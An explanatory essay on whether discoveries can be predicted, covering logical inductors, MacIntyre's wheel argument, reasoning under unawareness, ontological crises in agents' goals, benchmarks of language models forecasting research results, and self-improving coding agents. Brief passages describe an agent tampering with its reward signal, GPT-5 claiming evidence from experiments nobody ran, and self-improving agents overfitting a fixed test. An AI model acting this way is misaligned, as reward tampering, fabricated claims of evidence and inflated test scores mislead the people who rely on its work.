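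This is an exception to the idea that predicting a result in mathematics means proving it. The reasoner states a theorem and has good grounds for it, but couldn't write out the proof. Such a reasoner could not necessarily foresee mathematics as a whole. The result about theorems applies to lists that some fast program can write out, as Ramanujan's notebooks could be copied out one formula after another. For a single conjecture, which belongs to no obvious list, the theory guarantees only that its price will eventually approach $1 if a proof exists.

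### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor's price for a statement today is approximately the price it expects to set later, after more thinking. If it expected a higher price later, a trader could buy the share today and sell it then at a profit, as the bookmaker did with the engineer's ticket. So the rule about averages also holds, approximately, for discoveries that come from thinking alone. A mathematician who reasoned this way could expect to change her mind about a conjecture, but not to become more confident on average.

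Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of the reflection principle. If a logical inductor supposes that its later credence in a statement will be more than 95%, its credence under that supposition is about 95% or higher, even if its current credence without the supposition is low.

The principle needs an exception for statements about the reasoner's own prices. An example is "Tomorrow this statement will cost less than 50 cents." If it will cost exactly 50 cents, the statement is false, so on that supposition the reasoner should now give it a credence near 0, not 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by supposing only that tomorrow's price will be extremely close to 50 cents. The reasoner then can't tell which side of 50 cents the price will fall on, so its credence is about 0.5.

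Something similar happens with the kind of question that Wolpert's device could not answer. If a statement is true exactly when its own price today is less than 80 cents, the price gets closer and closer to 80 cents, until no fast trader can tell whether it is slightly above or below.

The program that Garrabrant and colleagues designed finds such prices as the pollster does, by looking for a forecast that is still correct after people react to it. It simulates more and more traders, each with a limited budget, and merges them into one. Because every trader must respond smoothly to prices, there is always a set of prices at which the merged trader can make almost nothing, and the program searches until it finds prices close enough to these. The merged trader can then gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars on day *n*, so its total gain always stays below $1.

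### How long the guarantees take

All of these guarantees are about the long run. The prices a logical inductor approaches, but may never reach, obey the laws of probability exactly, while its prices on any particular day may contradict each other. It learns to price the *n*th theorem on a list correctly by day *n*, but only for all large enough *n*, and the theory does not give a threshold. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process", but the guarantee that they trust their own later prices also holds only eventually.

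No program could work out, for every theorem and every target price below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above the target. With such a timetable, somebody could find out whether any given statement has a proof by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price was lower than the timetable allows for a theorem. If the statement has a proof, the first search will find it. If not, its price will settle somewhere below $1, and the second search will eventually succeed. But logicians have proved that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

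The guarantees also don't limit how long the early prices can be unreliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on a finite number of days does not stop a reasoner from being a logical inductor, so a logical inductor could set its prices at random for the first billion days. They say they did not intend the method for practical use. Their program is extremely slow, and it doesn't choose what to think about next, so it can't weigh the value of a proof against the effort of looking for one, as the engineer did with her test.

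An AI system would have to check its record to learn how far to trust its credences about its own research. If they were reliable, about three in ten of the ideas it gave a credence of 0.30 should have worked, and its upward and downward revisions should have roughly cancelled out. The record would cover only ideas the system had stated. A logical inductor has the same limit, because it can assign a probability to any statement in its language but not to a discovery that needs a concept the language lacks.

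## Ideas that cannot yet be stated

Some discoveries need a concept that nobody has yet. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives an example that he credits to Popper. A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is, and the man searches for words to describe a rim, spokes and a hub. He then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

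MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that rests on a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to spell out the concept. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, he counted this as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs, along with people's own undecided choices, their attempts to outguess each other, and chance. He thought the argument also applied outside science, for example to the first Athenian tragedies. Dallas Baptist University's teaching outline *After Virtue, 3rd edition* points out that historians may still be able to explain such innovations afterwards. MacIntyre added that computers built to imitate people would be no better than people at predicting new concepts, even if engineers could explain everything that happened in their circuits.

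### The wheel and the flying machine

MacIntyre's argument goes further than Popper's short remark. A chemist in 1798 could have guessed Haber's recipe, because hydrogen, nitrogen and iron already had names, and would have lacked only a reason to trust it. Someone without the concept of a wheel can't guess that wheels would work, or look for evidence that they would. He may not even be able to ask the relevant question. Mathematicians can state each Erdős problem exactly, but in 1890 nobody wondered how long radium takes to lose half its activity, because nobody had heard of radium or radioactivity.

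The argument covers fewer discoveries than Popper's. MacIntyre considers the objection that Jules Verne predicted flying machines, as did the myth of Icarus long before. He replies that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together, so the concept was new but not *radically* new. His reply is fair, but most inventions seem to be like the flying machine. Haber combined known gases under high pressure, and Campbell-Swinton's television used two electron beams, which physicists already knew how to make.

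Even the wheel may be a combination of old concepts. The man in MacIntyre's story explains it with the words he has, and he had presumably seen a log roll downhill. MacIntyre gives no test for when such a combination becomes a radically new concept, so the difference may be one of degree.

Having the concept of the wheel may also matter less than the story suggests. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but archaeologists have found no carts from the same period. The wheel changed history elsewhere because people used it for transport, which also required good roads, strong axles and animals to pull the load.

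MacIntyre gives another example that limits his own argument. A chess player has an identical twin, and the two always make the same move in the same endgame. While he is hesitating between moving his knight and his bishop, he learns that his brother faced this position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but he still can't predict that he will move the knight. Similarly, a man in the Stone Age could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones, referring to the wheel by what it does without having the concept.

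Critics might say that MacIntyre's thesis undermines itself, because if nobody can predict radical innovations, nobody can rule out that a genius will invent a theory that predicts them. MacIntyre admits that he has no proof against this, but says he cannot make sense of the suggestion. He could have added that a theory stating the new concepts would already contain them, so the genius would have made the innovations early rather than predicted them.

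### Possibilities missing from the list

Economists and logicians use "unawareness" to mean lacking the concept needed to state a possibility. This differs from thinking that something is impossible. A physicist in 1890 might have considered perpetual motion and given it a credence of 0, but she had no credence in radioactivity, because a credence has to be in some statement and she lacked the concept needed to make one about it.

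In decision theory, a person lists the possible states of the world and divides a total probability of 1 among them. Suppose that in 1890 a physicist finds a fogged photographic plate in a closed drawer, beside a piece of uranium ore. She assigns a probability of 0.6 to a light leak and 0.4 to fumes from a bottle in the drawer. Her credences obey the laws of probability, but she has given no probability to the correct explanation, that the uranium fogged the plate. Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896 that uranium salts can fog a wrapped plate in the dark.

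A more cautious physicist would add a catch-all, "something I have not thought of", and might give the leak a credence of 0.5, the fumes 0.3 and the catch-all 0.2. This leaves room for radioactivity, but she cannot easily revise the catch-all when new evidence comes in. Suppose she notices that the fog is darkest in one corner, which she would expect with probability 0.6 if light had leaked in and 0.2 if fumes were the cause. She can work out that the leak is now five times as likely as the fumes. But she has no way to tell how probable a dark corner is if the cause is something she has not thought of. If that probability is 0.01, her credence in the catch-all should fall to about 0.006, and if it is 0.9, her credence should rise to 0.33.

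The rule that a credence should equal its expected later value applies to the catch-all as a whole, so she should not expect her credence in it to rise on average. But the rule doesn't determine how much credence she should set aside for radioactivity in particular.

### Making room for a new idea

When Becquerel publishes his discovery, the physicist has to fit a new possibility into credences that already add up to 1. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, writes it as

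π₁(*E*) / π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*) / π₀(*F*)

where π₀ and π₁ are the person's credences before and after she learns of the new possibility, and *E* and *F* are any two events she could already state. The new possibility takes a share of the total, and the old ones shrink in proportion. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence removes possibilities and the rest grow in proportion, so this is the same process backwards.

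Suppose the physicist without a catch-all decides that radiation from the ore has a probability of 0.5. Her credences in the leak and the fumes were 0.6 and 0.4, so they fall to 0.3 and 0.2, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The rule determines only how she divides the remaining 0.5 between the leak and the fumes, not how much credence she should have in radiation.

The rule goes wrong if she instead sorts the explanations by place, into causes outside the drawer (light, 0.6) and causes inside it (fumes, 0.4). She could already state both possibilities, and together they cover every case, so a strict reading of the rule fixes them at 0.6 and 0.4. Radiation comes from inside the drawer, so it must share the 0.4 with fumes. She would then remain 60% sure that light had leaked in, even after reading that uranium fogs plates and remembering what was in the drawer. That is unreasonable,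 because the idea of radiation gives her a new way for the cause to have been inside the drawer and should make an inside cause more likely.

Defenders of the rule can reply that she has learned two things, a new concept and a fact about uranium. In Piermont's account, a person first makes room for the new possibility and then updates on the evidence in the usual way. This gives sensible answers but weakens the rule, because a defender can attribute any change in the ratio between two old possibilities to evidence.

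Separating the two is especially hard when another person supplies the idea. Suppose a contractor tells a homeowner about an expensive kind of foundation problem she has never heard of. He may have told her because the problem is common or because he wants to charge more, and her credences should depend on which reason she thinks he had. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a similar case, in which a buyer does not know a seller's costs and has not thought of some of his possible costs. It avoids the difficulty by applying the rule only to costs that the buyer cannot rule out once she learns of them.

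### Does probability apply at all?

*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a forum post, summarises a talk in which Deutsch argued that the future is fundamentally unpredictable because people do not know the possible outcomes, the steps that might lead to them, or the options they will have. He therefore rejected the use of expected utility (the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and considered it a mistake even to use the concept of probability here. As evidence, he listed predictions by clever people that failed because they depended on ideas nobody had yet found.

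But people do assign useful probabilities to things they have not thought of. Suppose a builder has renovated 50 old houses, and in 20 of them she ran into a problem that was not on her list, at an average cost of £10,000. She can't say what the next such problem will be, because if she could, it would be on the list. But she can use her record to add £4,000 (0.4 × £10,000) to her next quote, and she would lose money if she left it out.

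Deutsch could answer that rot and bad wiring are hardly new knowledge. The cost forecasts that Farmer and Lafond tested are a better reply, because some of the inventions behind the falling costs must have involved ideas that nobody could have stated when the forecast began, and the errors still grew roughly as the formula predicted.

A track record helps only while new surprises resemble the old ones. For decades, underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market sold American companies cover against claims that nobody could specify in advance. Claims over asbestos and pollution then contributed to losses of about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, far larger than any in the market's earlier record.

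Deutsch is therefore wrong to exclude probability altogether, but he has a point about the distant future. A forecast for the year 2200 would have to assign most of the credence to the catch-all, and nobody knows whether the outcomes it covers would be good or bad. An expected utility calculated from such a forecast would depend almost entirely on a made-up value for the catch-all.

The forum post's author also asks how Deutsch can know that a way of predicting is biased in a particular direction if the future is unknowable. Deutsch argues that technological progress can continue without limit, which sounds like a forecast. One of his defenders replies in the comments that Deutsch is claiming only that people can achieve this if they learn how, not predicting that they will. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that his optimism doesn't help us judge how likely a good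 future is.

### A machine that can list every design

MacIntyre's argument does not seem to apply to computers. Any process a computer can carry out can be written as a program in an ordinary programming language, so a computer can always express a design that is itself a program. It could even print every program in order of length, which raises the question of whether it already has every program that anybody will ever write.

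The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges described a library that holds every possible 410-page book in his 1941 story *The Library of Babel*. Like someone with the printout of every 1,000-character text, the librarians have a correct account of next century's physics but no reason to pick it over the false versions.

In a library of every possible book, the shelf number of the correct account would usually have to be about as long as the book, because it must distinguish that book from all the others. Anyone who could write out the number would already have the information in the book, so the library adds nothing.

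It is possible to predict finding an answer one doesn't have yet if the candidates can be listed and each can be tested quickly. A thief who can try all 1,000 combinations of a bicycle lock in an hour can safely predict that he will soon have the right one. The same method works in principle for programs, but there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits (125 characters). A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^283 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

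A machine has a design when it can pick it out from the alternatives with much less work than trying them all, and can then use it. By this standard, a new concept for a machine is a way of describing things that makes good designs shorter to state or quicker to find. Place-value notation did this for people. A medieval merchant could write any price he needed in Roman numerals, but multiplying them on paper was hard. Similarly, a machine may be able to print a description of a wheel in its old language and still lack the concept, because nothing leads it to that description rather than to the countless useless ones of the same length.

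If this is right, MacIntyre's argument largely reduces to Popper's when applied to such a machine, because the machine can state the discovery and lacks only grounds for choosing it.

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that a reasoner could begin with some credence in every program that might have produced its data, halving the credence for each extra bit of length. If the truth can be written as a program, this reasoner has already included it and needs no catch-all. But no computer can carry out the calculation exactly, and a 1,000-bit program would start with a credence of roughly 10^−301. A real machine can examine only a few hypotheses at a time. It has to put the rest in a catch-all for hypotheses it has not considered, even though it could print any one of them.

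MacIntyre also argued that logic rules out predicting the future of mathematics. He imagined a computer that could pick out some of the formulas that are unproved today but will be proved within ten years. He thought this impossible because the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no procedure can decide, for every formula, whether it is provable. But MacIntyre's computer has to identify only *some* formulas. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure that decides every statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication. A computer could use it to pick out provable statements that nobody has yet proved.

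### Goals stated in old concepts

When a system acquires new concepts, its goals may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers have written its goal in terms of its ontology, meaning its model of what the world contains. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it isn't obvious which states of the world count as having the right temperature.

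People have the same difficulty. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law on the inspection of fish oil applied to whale oil. A naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that under this law they were.

One solution is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because its sensors stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. The people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an agent that values only the signal may tamper with that signal.

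He proposes translating the goal instead. If *U* gives the value of each state in the old ontology, and a function φ converts each state in the new ontology to a state in the old one (or to probabilities of several), the agent can value a new state by applying φ and then *U*. To find φ, he also looks for a second function that converts old states to new ones, and chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent converts a new state to the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and converts the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives. The models should also agree on what the agent will see. A computer program searches for the two functions that minimize the total disagreement.

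De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five. The best of ten runs matched each end, and the location next to it, with its old counterpart. It split the new middle location almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other location had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

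This was an easy case, because the agent could see when it had reached the goal. If its goal had instead been to stand in the second location from the left, the same φ would give that location a value of 1 and the new middle location about 0.5. Those values are right if the programmers wanted the agent one step from the left-hand door, but wrong if they wanted it beside a machine that turns out to be in the middle. The agent could not work out which they wanted from the structure of the two models.

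De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, requires the agent's sensors and movements to stay the same, and takes too much computing for large models. He suggests that programmers might specify a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. They could then check in advance what the agent would pursue after adopting any ontology in the family. If it adopted one outside the family, it would have to translate the goal then, and the programmers could not have checked the result.

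## Machines that predict research results

A machine that can print every possible theory still needs a basis for choosing one. Old scientific papers may provide it, so researchers have trained computers on them and checked the forecasts against newer findings. In some tests the machine produced an idea, in others it judged an idea that people already had, and in others it only forecast what scientists would study next.

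### Clues in old papers

Thermoelectric materials turn differences in temperature into electricity. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, searched for new ones using a program with no built-in knowledge of chemistry. The program assigned 200 numbers to each word in about 3.3 million abstracts, including materials' formulas. It adjusted the numbers until they helped predict which words appear near each other, so words from similar contexts ended up with similar numbers. The researchers ranked materials by how similar their numbers were to those of "thermoelectric" and picked out high-ranking ones that had never appeared in an abstract with that word.

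To test what the method could have predicted, they trained a separate version for each of 18 cut-off years, using only abstracts from before that year. Over the next five years, scientists studied materials from a version's top 50 as thermoelectrics at, on average, eight times the rate of random materials that nobody had yet tried. The version trained on abstracts from before 2009 had a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium in its top five. Another group reported the compound in 2012, and it proved to be one of the best thermoelectrics known. Years later, scientists suggested two of the other four materials. By 2019 nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

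If somebody had run the program in 2009, its top five predictions would have included the compound before anyone reported it. The prediction would have had some basis, since the formula appeared among words that also accompany known thermoelectrics. But the other four predictions had much the same basis, and people would have had to make and measure the compounds to learn which were good.

The score also depends on what people choose to study. If the method picks an excellent material that nobody gets round to studying, the pick counts as a failure, even though Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, says in Berkeley Lab's account of the work that the method can find things "that people should study but haven't studied so far".

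Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, took researchers' attention into account in their forecasts. They linked each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions, and had a program follow these links at random. It might go from a property to a paper about it, then to one of the authors, then to another of her papers and a material in it. People working on the property are likely to hear about the materials the program reaches often. For energy materials, this method was roughly twice as accurate as the earlier one.

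Sourati and Evans also used their program to pick existing drugs and vaccines that might work against COVID-19. By the end of 2020, 36% to 38% of the picks were in clinical trials, compared with 10% for a method that used only the content of papers. They say their models succeed by "predicting human predictions". Drugs and vaccines enter trials because doctors think they are worth testing, so these figures measure how well the program predicted researchers' choices, not whether the picks worked.

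The method can also run in reverse, to look for promising hypotheses that scientists are unlikely to reach. Sourati and Evans cite the information scientist Don Swanson as a precedent. He noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which cuts off blood to the fingers, to thick blood, while another showed that fish oil thins blood. He suggested treating the disorder with fish oil, and later experiments supported him. Swanson made this conjecture himself rather than forecasting someone else's, since nobody in either field was about to make it. A machine that found such a link would also be making its own conjecture.

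### Choosing between two results

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also teaches them to predict the results of experiments. To build the test, called BrainBench, neuroscientists took 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed the results, for instance by replacing "decreases" with "increases", but left the background and methods alone. Each test-taker saw both versions and had to pick the real one. For the models, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the words in each version and counted the better-predicted version as its choice.

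The 15 models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists with an average of ten years' experience. Guessing would score 50%. Counting only the answers from people who rated their own expertise highest raised the human score to 66.2%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they must have been using the background and methods as well.

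Choosing between two stated results is much easier than finding one. Neuroscientists had already chosen the question and designed and run the experiment, and a colleague had supplied the only alternative answer. A perfectly reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers gives one bit of information. An answer that is right 81.4% of the time gives about 0.3 bits on average, while describing a new experiment and its result would take hundreds.

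A model can also make the choice without an explanation. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text running backwards also did very well on BrainBench. They had evidently learned which findings tend to go with which methods. Such patterns can be good grounds for a forecast, but they may not explain why the brain behaves as it does.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) considered BrainBench's format too easy, and in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* they made a test from independently written descriptions of ideas. They collected pairs of methods that AI researchers had compared in the same paper, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Each paper had compared its methods on at least three benchmarks, or standard tests. The task was to say which method had won on more of them, using descriptions that left out the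 results.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored about 52% on the 1,585 test pairs. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a program to find and summarise relevant papers, it scored 77%. The researchers also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority answers were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%), only seven more. Counting only the best expert on each topic, who could be identified only afterwards, would have raised the human score to 60%.

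A system might do well on such a test without judging the ideas. Researchers usually publish a new method because it beats the old ones, so picking the newer idea could score well. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as picking the more specialised idea. On pairs where a shortcut would have given the wrong answer, the system still averaged 68.5% accuracy.

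The version of Wen and colleagues' system that scored 77% names a winner without giving reasons. When they trained the system to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%. The only reason to trust its predictions is therefore its record, much as Hardy could trust Ramanujan's next formula because the earlier ones had been right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that smaller models, once trained, match or beat the leading models at comparing ideas, but it does not show how much this helps people decide what to try.

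A machine that only chooses between ideas could still make discoveries if another program gave it enough of them. Suppose it compares 1,024 ideas in a knockout tournament with ten rounds. If it judges each match correctly 77% of the time, the best idea wins with probability 0.77^10, or about 7%. That is about 75 times the chance of picking it at random, but the tournament would still usually miss it.

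### Predicting without a list of answers

In the most direct test so far, language models predicted the numerical results of new experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) started with working programs for eight past competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs or predicting taxi fares. Three language models proposed and implemented 288 changes to the programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five leading models predicted each new score from the old program, its score and the proposed change. The researchers analysed the 269 changes that remained after they excluded failed runs and unusable predictions.

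Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. The squared correlation between its predicted changes and the real ones was 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the other models, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would yield about 70% of the gain from choosing the best idea, because the correlation is 0.7, the square root of 0.49.

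A prediction that was always half the real change would also have a squared correlation of 1, so this measure does not detect errors in size. All five models underestimated large changes, and even Opus 5.5 predicted only about 60% of their size on average. The models also sometimes got the direction wrong. GPT-6 Astra, instructed to make the dog-breed program worse, proposed making one of its settings ten times as strong. Opus 5.5 agreed that this would do clear harm, but the change clearly improved the program.

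Here the machines did come up with the ideas, and they had some reason to expect particular results. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first but cannot replace the experiments. They ran each change only once, so chance may explain some of the errors. They also tested small programs, not the training of large models.

Models are worse at predicting results in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some multiple-choice and others requiring an explanation or a number. Fifteen models, the newest from 2025, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The models' accuracy fell when the researchers removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, so part of their ability was recognising a plausible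 answer that someone else had written.

The experts were much better than the models at telling which results they could predict. They were right on about 80% of the questions they considered most answerable without an experiment, and on about 5% of those they considered impossible to answer that way. The models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they claimed to be. In BrainBench, confident models were more often right, which may be because the two studies measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from how much more surprising one version was to the model than the other, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves. A model's calculations may contain information about its reliability that is missing from its self-ratings.

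Other researchers have asked machines to produce the idea itself. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that had most influenced a real AI paper, and asked them to write the title and abstract of the paper that followed. A language model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real one. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and a version that could search the earlier literature averaged 5.86. One of the influential papers, submitted as the answer, scored 4.31, so the models' attempts were only a little closer to the real paper than the earlier work was.

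Ajith and colleagues also had their programs generate a year of imaginary papers, each adding to the literature that later ones built on. These papers were less varied than the real ones from the same period, and they became more and more alike. A system that extended its forecasts this way would increasingly be predicting its own output.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is less helpful. The researchers gave a system a research community's papers up to a certain date, let it list up to five ideas, and checked these against later papers. In their 624 trials, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but the Qwen forecasts were also broader. Li and colleagues could not tell how much this had raised the scores. It may have raised them a lot, since a forecast that researchers will find better ways to detect a chatbot's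 errors is almost certain to match some later paper, even though it includes no method for detecting them.

### Keeping the answers out

A model trained on text that reports a result can recall the result instead of predicting it. Tshitoyan and colleagues could prevent this because their program was small enough to retrain for each cut-off year. The largest language models cost far too much to retrain this way, so researchers usually test them on findings newer than their training data, or look for signs that the answers were in that data.

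For BrainBench, Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts, as they had Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. They found none, but they also found none for scientific articles that were definitely in some models' training data, so this check could not rule out that an abstract had appeared there once. A better check was to train small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, the years before the test. The largest scored 72%, which is below the big models' average but above the experts', so memorization cannot fully explain the machines' lead.

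In the test by Wen and colleagues, at least one idea in every pair dated from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search program could find only papers from before then. They also tried 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which had taken human researchers an average of 103 hours each, so no model could have read the results. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

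Sehwag and colleagues used papers from after March 2025 and turned off web search. Some of their models came out late in 2025, so their training data may have included a few of the papers, though the models' low scores suggest that this did not help much. Bansal and colleagues had the strongest protection against leaked results, because the results did not exist until they ran the experiments. But the competitions were old and public, and the models' training data probably included accounts of what had worked in them.

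Test questions can also reveal part of the answer. People who already know the result write the introduction to a real abstract and choose background to suit it, which may have helped the models in BrainBench. In the main test in *PreScience*, the models were given the influential earlier papers, which were a large hint. When Ajith and colleagues asked programs to predict which earlier papers a team would build on, even the best got only about 6% or 7% of their top guesses right. Much of the work of having an idea may lie in seeing which old papers belong together, and the models in the main test didn't have to do this.

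### When a forecast is a discovery

In *PreScience*, one of GPT-5's attempts to predict a paper scored 9 out of 10. The real paper, from September 2025, showed that a language model's internal activity reveals whether it has the information to answer a question. GPT-5 wrote an abstract with nearly the same finding and claimed to have evidence from experiments, but nobody had run the experiments it described. It had worked out the finding in some detail only by searching earlier papers, and the real researchers still had to find out whether it was true.

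According to the short version of Popper's argument, anyone who can state a discovery and give grounds for it already has it. This is true of the conjecture but not of the result. When Opus 5.5 correctly predicts that a change will improve a program, somebody has already thought of the change and there is already a reason to expect it to work, but it still has to be tested. About one time in five, Opus 5.5 wrongly predicts whether a change will help or harm, so a researcher who skipped the test would sometimes keep a harmful change or discard a useful one, like the improvement to the dog-breed program.

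A more reliable predictor can make it unnecessary to test each prediction. Biologists often use the protein shapes predicted by Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold without measuring them first, because the program did very well in blind trials on shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. For many proteins, AlphaFold's prediction is the discovery, and Popper's claim holds because the machine has made that discovery early.

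## What a self-improving program knows about its next version

Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the effects of changes to other programs, and a self-improving program has to do the same for changes to itself. Many self-improving programs are coding agents, which consist of a language model and ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, lets it read and edit files, and runs the code it writes. That software is also a set of files, so the agent can edit it like any other program.

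### One round, step by step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent whose editing tool could at first change a file only by replacing the whole of it. A later version of the agent could replace a single passage. A change like this takes five steps:

1. The agent proposes the change, such as "let the tool replace one passage at a time". It now knows what the change should achieve, but it has no code.
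2. It writes the change. It now has the complete design.
3. It estimates how much the change will help. It now has odds, which may come from its own judgement or from the record of earlier changes.
4. It tests the new version on a set of programming tasks. It now has a score, although other tasks would have given a somewhat different one.
5. It keeps the new version or discards it. A version that it keeps can go on to propose changes of its own, and the agent has not seen any of those.

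The short version of Popper's argument concerns the content of a discovery, and the agent has all the content after step 2. It still does not know what the change is worth, which depends on how well the new version will do its tasks and what later versions it will lead to. A good proposal does not guarantee good results on either count. Zhang and colleagues found that agents could write the same editing feature in different ways, with very different effects on their scores.

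### A machine that waits for proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The design remains theoretical. The machine starts with two pieces of software, one that works on its task in whatever way its programmers chose and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources computation uses, which events count as rewards, what the programmers know about the environment, and the machine's initial code.

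The machine's goal is to make its utility as high as possible. Schmidhuber typically defines this as the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, *T* is the last moment the machine runs, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes.

The searcher runs programs that produce rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with a proof about that rewrite. When it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code as it is, the machine makes the rewrite immediately. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the searcher. The machine therefore gets the new design and the reason to adopt it at the same time.

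If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. The machine can sometimes prove this without knowing what the better rewrite would be. Suppose a rewrite doubles the searcher's speed and changes nothing else. The new searcher finds within half an hour whatever the old one would have found in the next hour. If finding a rewrite sooner is never worse, the machine can prove that switching is better. But if a rewrite makes the machine 5% better at its task and halves the searcher's speed, whether switching is better depends on how good the later rewrites would be, and the machine may be unable to prove anything about them.

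By Gödel's theorem, some rewrites may be useful even though no proof of their usefulness exists, and the machine has to ignore them. A real machine also has to ignore any rewrite whose proof takes too long to find. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because he thinks humans cannot do much with an unprovable rewrite either. But engineers often adopt unproved changes after testing them.

Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for today's agents. A tool that runs tests may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, and nobody can derive from axioms how a language model will react to it. A defender of the Gödel machine could add probabilities to the axioms, so that the machine could prove that a change is a good bet once it has passed certain tests. The machine would then have to run the tests, and its conclusions would be only as good as the probabilities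 it was given.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel machine accepts changes based on tests. It starts with a single agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the machine picks an agent from an archive, and that agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new version attempts 10 tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. It attempts another 140 only if it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two.

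The archive keeps every version that still works, even if it performs poorly. Versions with high scores or few offspring are more likely to produce the next version, but every version has some chance.

On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects, the original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best version solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models stayed the same throughout each search, so the gains came from the software around them.

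The score in step 4 can overstate how good a version is. During the Polyglot search, agents attempted at most 50 of the tasks, and the best version solved 38.0% of those but only 30.7% of the full set. The 50 tasks were no easier in general, since the original agent scored about 14% on both. The system had picked this version because it did well on those 50 tasks, and some of its success on them was probably luck or a special fit to them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeatedly selecting on a fixed test may encourage changes that suit only that test.

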